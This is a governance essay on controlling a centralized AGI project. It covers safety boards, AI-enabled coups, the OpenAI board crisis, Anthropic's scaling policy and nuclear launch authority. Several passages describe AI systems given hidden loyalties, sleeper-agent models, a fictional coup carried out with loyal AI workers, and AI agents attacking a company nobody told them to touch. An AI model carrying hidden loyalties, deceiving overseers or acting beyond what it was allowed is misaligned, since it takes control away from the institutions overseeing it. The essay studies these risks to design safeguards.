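The pauses show that rivals can hold back, but mostly for weeks and usually after something had gone wrong. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a pause with other laboratories, and adds that they may find it hard to agree.

In a merged project, a pause would not give the lead to another member laboratory, and the staff could see for themselves whether training had stopped. But there would be only one decision about whether to pause, so if the project's leaders chose to continue, no other laboratory would be setting an example of restraint.

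### Keeping several developers under common rules

Governments could remove many separate decisions without merging the laboratories. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring every company to get a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable system. No laboratory could then lawfully take that step alone, although all five would still exist. Some critics say rules this strict amount to centralization under another name, although the central body would not own the models, and the companies could still watch each other and compete for customers.

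OpenAI and Anthropic now want something similar. OpenAI proposes that companies show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Such rules need a common measure. OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A merged project could use the same set of tests throughout.

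National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal.

### Bostrom's open global investment

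Bostrom, who helped formulate the unilateralist's curse, proposes leaving AGI to companies open to investment from people and governments worldwide. The country where a company is based would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the company. Foreign governments would have shares and votes, which would give them less reason to build a rival or sabotage the project. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to arrange than a new international organization because it uses existing company law and property rights.

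The open investment model works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. He thinks competition is good if AGI is much like other technologies. But if AGI could escape human control, the leading developer must be able to pause, and close competitors make that harder. With several companies, one might refuse to build a harmful product and another might build it instead. Because open investment allows several companies, it does little by itself to reduce the number of separate decisions.

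Wide ownership also does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others, perhaps for founders, carry 1,000. With those figures, someone who owned 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom stresses that the figures are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

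### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, describes a future with many more developers. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they make all AI research public so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The deal rests on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers.

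Plan A looks like the worst arrangement if we only count actors. If each company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint risk is 4.9% with five companies and 26% with thirty. Thirty companies would each need about a sixth of that individual risk to match the five. Plan A therefore depends on whether openness and slow progress can reduce the risk at every company by that much. They might, because every company would see the others' mistakes and none could gain much by rushing. But publishing research is itself a release, and nobody could take the knowledge back if the deal collapsed.

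One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private companies would survive under Plan A. The reader argues that if politicians really believed superintelligence was so dangerous, the American government would take the companies over, which existing law might allow. Plan A would then become a set of national projects, each run by a head of government.

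## The director and the project's own safety rules

A single project would need a director to run it from day to day, whoever owned it. The rules would presumably forbid the director from training or deploying a system that the safety authority had rejected. A director who wanted to go ahead anyway would seldom need to defy the rule openly, because the director would control the project's computers, appointments, information and timetable.

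The director decides which teams get chips, and can quietly favor one. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that chief executives could also demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

A director who appoints the safety authority's members may never have to overrule it. Suppose the authority is a board of five and each independent member approves a harmful proposal 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier example. The table gives the chance that the board approves a harmful proposal the director favors when some members always vote with the director.

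| Members who always side with the director | Approval needs 3 of 5 votes | Approval needs 4 of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 29.3% |

If the board decides by simple majority, two members loyal to the director make the risk thirteen times as high, even though the director is still one vote short of controlling the board.

The board also depends on what the project's staff tell it. The Forethought researchers point out that leaders might be able to hide how capable their internal models are, and that as of April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose this. Once AI systems do the research, a small group could train stronger models without involving anyone else.

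A director who controls the timetable can bring a question to the board late, when half the project already relies on the new system and stopping it would be very expensive. The director can also create urgency by pointing to a foreign rival. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. For an AGI project run by the US government, she proposes keeping the office that tracks foreign AI strictly separate from the teams building AGI, so that those teams could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

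Today all these methods depend on people to write the code, start the training run and keep quiet about it, and any of those people may refuse or talk.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and they needed soldiers or officials to cooperate. The Forethought report on coups argues that AI much more capable than that of 2025 could remove this need if a leader had exclusive access to it, or if it was openly or secretly loyal to them. The same methods would work for a director who only wanted to deploy a system that the board had rejected.

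Open loyalty means replacing staff with AI systems that obey one leader. In one of the report's examples, a laboratory trains a system to take over from senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers refuse because the limits would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are wrong but legal, possibly including an order to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders tend to want obedient systems anyway and it is hard to specify when an AI should disobey someone with the authority to give orders.

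An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. The director would first replace human researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the director. Each generation would do the same to the next until one was running weapons or government offices. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought researchers thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work. If AI systems did that work, no human researchers would be there to notice.

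Exclusive access means one person or a small group has far better AI than everyone else. The researchers estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an expert-level system, if such systems were as efficient as the human brain. A director with sole use of them could hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign. The director might not need to overpower the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the other forces from intervening. The researchers expect access to narrow as models become more dangerous. The public would lose access first, then most employees, and few staff would need it once AI did the research.

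A fictional scenario in the report combines all three. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus under its director, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. Security tests find nothing because no other organization has AI good enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He sincerely wanted to prevent misuse at first, so a check for bad motives might well have cleared him for the job.

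### What a single project makes easier, and what it could copy

When several laboratories are at a similar level, each can use its own systems to check the others', and an army can buy from more than one supplier. In a single project with a long lead, only the project's own staff could look for hidden loyalties in its AI systems, and the AI tools they used might have the same loyalties. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. If the government relied on the project for everything, a single flaw could affect every system at once. The Forethought researchers therefore expect a single project to increase the risks from hidden loyalties and exclusive access.

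The number of projects matters less for open loyalty. The researchers think the head of a private company may find it especially easy to demand obedient AI workers, while a government project might face more scrutiny. But a single project would weaken one existing check, because staff who resigned in protest would have no other frontier laboratory to join.

The researchers advise governments to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If one exists anyway, it could adopt most of their safeguards:

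- It could train its models to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant a hidden loyalty, and have several people review the logs for attempts.
- It could require several people's permission to use a model without safety restrictions, or avoid making such models.
- It could give different human teams control of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.
- It could compute a digital fingerprint of each model's weights right after training and store copies in several places, so that later tampering would show up.
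- It could appoint a team to try to plant a hidden loyalty under realistic conditions, to see whether the other defenses catch it.

These controls would have to work against the most senior people, including the director. For outside oversight, the researchers suggest legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments.

A single project could not adopt the recommended safeguard of building military AI with systems from several independent projects. It would also struggle to find outside auditors with AI as good as its own. An international project could recruit auditors from its member states, but their AI tools would be either weaker than the project's or made by the project.

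The researchers admit that a director might remove the safeguards on the way to power. They reply that some safeguards, such as contract terms with a government, need another party's consent to change. They also think many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Events at two AI companies have already shown how well rules and boards work on the people they are supposed to restrain.

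### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). Employees revolted over the decision (Good Morning America, *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, 2024), and Altman had his job back within four days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement, while Adam D'Angelo kept his.

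The dispute tested the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, not a safety veto. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, said the old board's concerns had nothing to do with product safety or security, and that there had been "simply a breakdown in trust". But any veto depends on the power to dismiss, because a board that cannot dismiss a director who ignores its veto has little else to threaten them with.

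The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had acted in good faith and within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the firm also found the board had not realized how much the firing would destabilize the company. These findings deserve some caution because OpenAI announced them through a committee of the new board and published only a summary. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) reports that Toner and McCauley wished the new board well but said that "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

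The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but in practice it needed the staff's consent. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* traces much of the company's conflict to its structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a fast-growing business. That growth gave many people a stake in keeping the company stable, whatever the nonprofit's mission required. A government-funded project might face less commercial pressure, but its staff could be just as loyal to a popular director. Mass refusal by staff can stop a director's dangerous order, but it can also stop a board from removing the director.

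AI workers could make it much easier or nearly impossible for a board to dismiss the director. If they took instructions from whoever lawfully held the office, the board could replace the director without losing the workforce. If they were loyal to the director personally, the board might have nobody left to carry out its decision. A project could prepare by naming an acting director in advance and by giving the board, rather than the director, control over who can command the AI workers.

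### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

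Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that some outsiders now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. A personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both seem right, since the rules allowed the change but many people had relied on the pledge as if it could not be changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

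Under the new policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes to it, so the people the policy restrains draft its amendments. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body that cannot veto them. Anthropic made four more revisions by 8 July. One let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But another required the company to give the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

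The same two people also make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to deploy. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, and need both bodies' approval in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic recommends that all developers restrict what even their chief executives can do with internal models once AI can greatly speed up AI research, but says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. It does plan to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders.

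Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong safety case, or if all its close competitors have better protections. In its July version, it also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The training pause that Nolan reported and the later delay to its next model that the Associated Press reported show that leaders can stop without a pledge when they want to. A pledge is needed when they would rather continue, and Anthropic withdrew its own before such a case had arisen.

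A single project could not fully rely on Anthropic's excuse, since no rival company could get ahead during a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse counts this as a key advantage of a government project. Five months before the change, she pointed out that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A director could still make the same argument about China or any other country outside the project.

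### A safety board created by law

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a safety board with legal power to approve or forbid the project's main decisions. The director could not change the board's powers, because that would take another act of Congress. She bases the idea partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules for American reactors. Another model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject.

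Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts in catastrophic AI risks, with full votes. On the Manhattan Project, four physicists only advised the committee that counseled the president on nuclear matters. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the members the way members of the nuclear safety board are appointed. The president chooses up to five people, with help from a list kept by the National Academy of Sciences, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. If the AGI board had five members appointed this way and needed four votes to approve a risky step, members of one party could not approve it alone.

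The board would vote before the project trained a large model at a new level of computing power, before researchers used a new model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power. At each point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. Risky or irreversible steps would need a supermajority and smaller ones a simple majority. Board members would have the same access to data centers, staff and information as contractors on site. Any technical worker could stop a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from higher up, and the board would decide when to resume. The president could also order a halt.

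Two other bodies would make it harder to mislead the board. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its safety rules and whether those rules work. It could have its own inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. A 1983 National Research Council report on managing hazards, mainly chemicals, recommended clearly distinguishing measuring risks from deciding what to do about them, but it did not recommend assigning the two jobs to separate staffs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staffs because rivalry between countries could distort the estimates.

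### What the proposal leaves open

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how members would join the board but not what would protect them from dismissal. If the director, or a president who supported the director, could replace two members, the risk under a simple majority might rise from 3.1% to 40.5%, as in the table above. Fixed terms and a rule allowing dismissal only for misconduct would help if courts enforced them.

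The project could also start training models before it had a board. A president might be able to set up the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts, though experts dispute how far this power goes. Creating the board, however, would require a vote in Congress. A director with several months' head start would already have hired the staff and written the procedures that the board was meant to check.

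The proposal mainly guards against accidentally losing control of an AI. Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside the scope of her report, although she wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, possibly with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Her board would focus on the largest training runs, but a director might not need one to give a model hidden loyalties. The Forethought researchers warn that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could produce a model that ignores its rules, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time. To catch hidden loyalties, a board would have to watch small runs too, or at least let auditors compare the models in use with their stored fingerprints.

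Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to other officials, partly to keep the board from gaining too much power. She accepts that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival can change how much risk people tolerate. A director could therefore take decisions away from the board, for example by presenting a risky deployment as national strategy.

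It is also unclear who would count as an expert. In a survey of 111 AI specialists that she cites, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Whoever decided which credentials counted would have a good deal of influence over how the board voted.

If the board did its job, it might have to withhold approval for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so strict rules would delay AGI until the science improved. She thinks the project should accept the delay. A director under pressure to deliver might instead ask Congress to change the law.

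## Heads of government who could override a safety decision

Even if the project's director always obeyed the safety board, the director's superior might not. If a government ran the project, that superior would be a president or prime minister. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would let the American president halt the project, but a president may also want to go ahead after the board has refused. The closest precedent for letting one leader take a catastrophic step on personal judgment is the American president's "sole authority" to order the use of nuclear weapons.

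### How a launch order reaches the crews

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes the military waking up the president, because missiles seem to be on the way, from the president waking up the military. Planners built the system for an incoming attack, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, but the president's power is the same in both cases. An aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase holding the war plans, so a president can begin the process at any hour. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes what happens next:

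1. The president joins a conference with advisers, who would normally include the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options.
2. The president chooses a prepared plan or asks for a new one, which could take hours or days to draw up.
3. The Pentagon's war room asks the president for a code printed on a card known as the "biscuit".
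4. If the code matches, the war room sends a message shorter than a tweet directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. It contains the plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another that authenticates the order.
5. The crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe. If the two match, they launch.

Missiles in silos could be in the air within five minutes of the president's decision, and submarine missiles in about fifteen.

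Nobody who receives a president's nuclear launch order has a legal veto over it. The biscuit, the card of codes the president carries, only verifies who gave the order. Contrary to a common belief, the defense secretary does not confirm it. According to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. Strategic Command receives the order at the same moment as the crews, so any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. The president is the only person exempt from the rule that two people must act together when handling the weapons.

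Blair writes that in exercises and real alerts, key advisers often failed to join the call in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on it.

In 2017, the head of Strategic Command and a retired former head both offered reassurance that officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal. Blair is more skeptical. Military lawyers have already approved the prepared plans for certain circumstances, and the generals never explained what they would consider illegal. The duty to refuse also doesn't cover an order that is lawful but a terrible mistake.

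### Why one person decides

The US president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons began as a way to restrain the military. President Truman had been in office for less than two weeks when the head of the Manhattan Project briefed him from a memo written on the assumption that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order to drop it. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. The National Security Council made this formal policy in 1948.

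The policy replaced many possible decision points with one, much as a merger of AI laboratories would. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) thinks the fear of eager generals was probably justified at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice.

Speed became the other reason. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. After detection and briefing, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair puts it at six or less in some situations. An enemy that believed the president could not respond in time might be more tempted to strike. Weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one, a tension Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that nuclear states have balanced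 these two requirements differently at different times.

Wellerstein points out that civilian control does not mean one civilian must decide alone, since a rule could require two to agree. The case for letting one person decide therefore depends mostly on speed, which matters far less when the president is considering a first strike.

### Three attempts to find or make a check

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order to turn his key was lawful and came from a sane president. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) calls this a question with no good answer. Hering put the question in writing at his instructor's request, and the Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. It had a reason to worry, because a launch system would be unreliable if every crew first had to be convinced that the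 president was sane. But Hering was asking about safeguards above his own level, which he described to Radiolab (2017) as "checks and balances at the top level". Wellerstein asks who should judge the president's sanity if an officer in a silo should not.

In August 1974, during President Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had a scheme to vet any orders from Nixon or the White House and potentially cancel them, according to *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office. He revealed it to reporters after Nixon resigned, which infuriated the new president, Gerald Ford. Some accounts add that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was part of the arrangement. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) notes that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene, and that it is unclear what would have happened if Nixon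 had given an order.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, acted similarly on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd supporting President Trump attacked the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned him to ask about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021), Milley wrote that he assured her there was no chance of an illegal launch, met briefly with senior officers to "refresh on these procedures", and informed the acting defense secretary.

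A book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarized in The Japan Times (2021), gives a stronger version. In their account, Milley told the officers to consult him before carrying out any launch order and had each of them agree aloud, which he considered an oath. Milley denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. He said he belonged to the "chain of communication", and he had some basis for this because a plan Trump had signed routed such messages through the chairman. But the plan applied "unless otherwise directed", so Trump could have left him out.

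Neither Nixon nor Trump gave an order that tested these checks. Both checks relied on a senior official who distrusted the president, officers willing to wait for that official, and a president who did not bypass them. If an informal check stopped half of all wrongful orders, it would cut the effective count from 1 to about a half. Nobody can say whether the true share is a half or close to zero. An official with the power to block a reckless order could also block a justified one, and voters have no way to judge a safeguard they don't know about. Wellerstein asks people who trust these vetoes why they don't want to make them formal. He thinks an improvised veto may be the worst arrangement, because it adds uncertainty to a crisis.

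### Requiring a second signature

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose requiring two certificates for a first strike. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. Betts and Waxman argue that it would also strengthen the president, since officers would have less reason to doubt an order that carried both certificates. The requirement would also protect against a hacker or a rogue aide.

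Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists instead suggested the next two officials in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. If the military could not reach them in time, the president would decide alone.

Some members of Congress want Congress to have a role in launch decisions. The best-known bill, reintroduced in 2025, would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A milder bill would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a launch order if Congress had not declared war. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks such bills are unlikely to advance in the current political climate.

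The main objection to requiring other people's consent before a president can launch nuclear weapons is that delay weakens deterrence. The essay *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* answers the question in its title with "in a word, no". An enemy might hope to paralyze the system by killing one of the people who must consent, or might doubt that they would agree in time. Blair adds that Congress could be too slow if, say, North Korea were clearly about to fire. Allies who rely on American protection may also want the United States to keep the option of striking first.

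Exempting enemy attacks answers much of the objection about delay, and two cabinet members can decide far faster than Congress. Their weakness is that the president appoints them and can dismiss them. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused and were out of office by the end of the evening. The next official in line carried out the order.

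### Rules in other nuclear states

Wellerstein compares what researchers believed about other countries' rules in 2019. Secrecy makes all of these accounts uncertain.

| Country | Whose agreement a launch needs |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The prime minister |
| India and Pakistan | The prime minister, as head of a national nuclear authority |
| France | The president and a senior military aide, who each hold half of the codes |
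| Russia | Two of three people: the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff. The president may have to be one of them. |
| China | The heads of two committees |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defense minister, or another minister if one person holds both posts |

The French, Russian and Israeli rules suggest that a country can require a second person's agreement without giving up deterrence. China's rule offers less protection than it seems to, because the head of state leads both committees. An AI project that required agreement from more than one office would need to forbid anyone from holding two of them.

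### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A training run for a frontier model takes weeks or months. If a safety board refused to approve one, a president would almost always have time to consult other people, so the best argument for sole authority, that there is no time to consult, would not apply. There may be exceptions, such as a government under attack by another country's AI that needs to deploy a stronger system of its own within hours.

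Extra time would also help a president who wanted to get around the rules. Few presidents could replace a defense secretary while missiles were in flight, but replacing two members of a safety board over a month might be easy. Protecting officials from dismissal therefore matters more for an AI project than for a nuclear launch.

An override would also be harder to recognize than a nuclear launch order. Everyone who receives a launch order knows what it is, and it normally comes through one channel, so Schlesinger and Milley could tell officers what to watch for. A head of government could continue a forbidden training run by calling it an extension of an approved one, splitting it into pieces too small for the board to review, or moving it to a military program with different rules. The engineers might see only an ordinary work assignment. If AI systems did the work, there might be no equivalent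 of a launch crew to refuse.

Decisions about overriding an AI safety board would also come up more often than decisions about using nuclear weapons. No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but an AI project might reach a safety checkpoint several times a year. If a head of government had a 5% chance of wrongly overriding each of the board's refusals, the chance of at least one wrongful override in twenty refusals would be 64%. A single override might do less harm than a nuclear strike, since the project could still stop the training run or keep the finished model locked up. That is a reason to accept somewhat looser rules for training than for releasing weights.

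Rival nations could still make waiting seem dangerous. Blair uses "jamming" to describe how the nuclear system pushes a president to retaliate before the facts are clear. In 1979 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. He was about to phone Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. A failed computer chip had caused it.

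The American missile warning system compares data from two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, and a false alarm cannot last much longer than real missiles would take to arrive. No comparable instrument measures how close a rival is to AGI. A mistaken estimate of a rival's progress could go uncorrected for years, and a president could sincerely rely on it to justify one override after another.

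### What American officials can do in 2026

The appeal to urgency is already part of American policy. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). As director of national intelligence, he is also responsible for intelligence on foreign AI programs. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to keep the people who assess rivals apart from the people building AGI. Clayton is not building anything himself, but his two roles seem to raise a similar conflict of interest.

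Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* describes the task force as a coordinating body that reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend government action, including how to respond better to AI incidents "under existing authorities". Nothing in this description gives Clayton or Trump a power like launch authority, which would let them order a laboratory to train or release a model. Neither does the companies' recent promise to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding".

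A president might have other legal means, such as the disputed use of the Defense Production Act. The United States has no national AGI project whose safety board a president could overrule. If it created one, the president might claim authority over it as commander in chief, the role that supports sole authority over nuclear weapons, especially if the military ran the project. Wellerstein considers that argument weak even for nuclear weapons, because the Constitution divides the war powers between the president and Congress. Limits on the president would be easier to set in the law that created the project than to impose after a president had started using the power.

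### One to stop, several to proceed

American nuclear doctrine gives the president sole authority both to start nuclear operations and to end them. An AI project could separate the two powers. Any one of several officials could stop a training run or deployment, but several of them would have to agree before it went ahead.

The simplest version gives each official a permanent veto. With the same error rates as in the earlier example, a head of government deciding alone would let through 15.9% of harmful steps and 84.1% of good ones. If the head of the safety board also had to agree, the figures would fall to 2.5% and 70.8%. With a third person with a veto, perhaps from an allied government, they would fall to 0.4% and 59.6%.

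A temporary stop would block fewer good steps than a permanent veto. Suppose there are five officials: the head of government, the head of the safety board, one legislative leader from each of two parties, and a representative of the allies. Any of them can suspend a step for 30 days, once per decision, and the project can then resume only if three of the five agree. As in an ordinary majority vote of five, 3.1% of harmful steps and 96.9% of good ones would then go ahead. The head of government could vote to proceed but could not override a suspension alone.

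Suspensions would also delay good steps. As with a five-member veto, at least one official would mistakenly object to a good step 57.8% of the time. If a project had to take twenty good steps one after another, 30-day suspensions would delay it by an average of 347 days. Seven-day suspensions would reduce the average delay to 81 days, but would leave less time to examine the evidence. The delays would be shorter if officials used the power sparingly, since the example assumes that they object whenever they have doubts.

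Some heads of government would use the power to suspend the project for other purposes. One could threaten a suspension unless the others gave way on trade, or could stop a rival team's work and let a favored team continue. Allowing only one suspension per decision would reduce the damage. Switching off the safety monitoring would count as releasing the system, so it should need several people's agreement.

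The emergency exception would be the hardest part to write. Betts and Waxman can exempt an enemy attack because satellites and radar can detect one. An AI project could let its head of government act alone during an attack that several agencies had independently confirmed, and the permission could expire after a few days. A report that a rival was about to reach AGI should not qualify, because the head of government who wanted to go ahead could also be the one deciding whether to believe it.

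## Rival teams and AI agents that act without approval

A president or director can override a safety decision by giving an order. Teams below them lack that authority, but they have chips, staff and technical knowledge, and may not accept a decision they argued against. AI agents pose a similar problem. These are AI models that run programs and use other software to carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, about 700 of them attacked a company that nobody had told them to interact with.

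### How teams inside one organization compete

Researchers want more chips than they have, so one team's experiment usually delays another's. Teams also compete for control of strategy and for credit, which affects promotions and hiring. A merged project would bring together people who had spent years at rival companies and might still disagree about which kind of model to build and how to make it safe.

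A team that loses such a dispute could go ahead quietly, for example by running a forbidden experiment on chips assigned to an approved one. If a project has ten teams and each has a 2% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18.3%. If someone outside the team also had to release the chips, and wrongly agreed one time in ten, that chance would fall to 2%. A second signer from the same team would help much less, since they would probably want the same result.

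A losing team could also appeal to a powerful outsider, or leave and start again elsewhere. Historians know more about these two responses because they happen partly in public.

### Teller and the second weapons laboratory

In 1951 Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was the only laboratory designing America's nuclear weapons. It worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of them. The physicist Edward Teller had argued since the war for a hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the AEC to develop one. According to OSTI's *Edward Teller*, a page from the US Energy Department, Teller still disagreed with Los Alamos's senior staff about how to proceed, and he decided that the country needed a second laboratory.

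In December 1951 Teller put the idea of a new laboratory to the AEC's scientific advisers, whose chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. They refused. Tom Ramos's *The Second Weapons Lab* (Physics and History, 2020) describes how Teller got around them. The Air Force wanted hydrogen bombs for its long-range bombers, and its chief scientist, David Griggs, invited Teller onto its science board. Griggs and the board's chairman then arranged for Teller to brief the secretary of defense in March 1952. That led to a briefing for a subcommittee of the National Security Council, where the Pentagon and the secretary of state backed the laboratory. The AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, attended and gave in. Ramos thinks physicist friends had kept Griggs informed about the dispute, but he knows of no records that confirm it.

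The Pentagon supported Teller and had a formal right to intervene in the thermonuclear program. Truman had directed the AEC and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work jointly, as Foster, the acting defense secretary, reminded Dean in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

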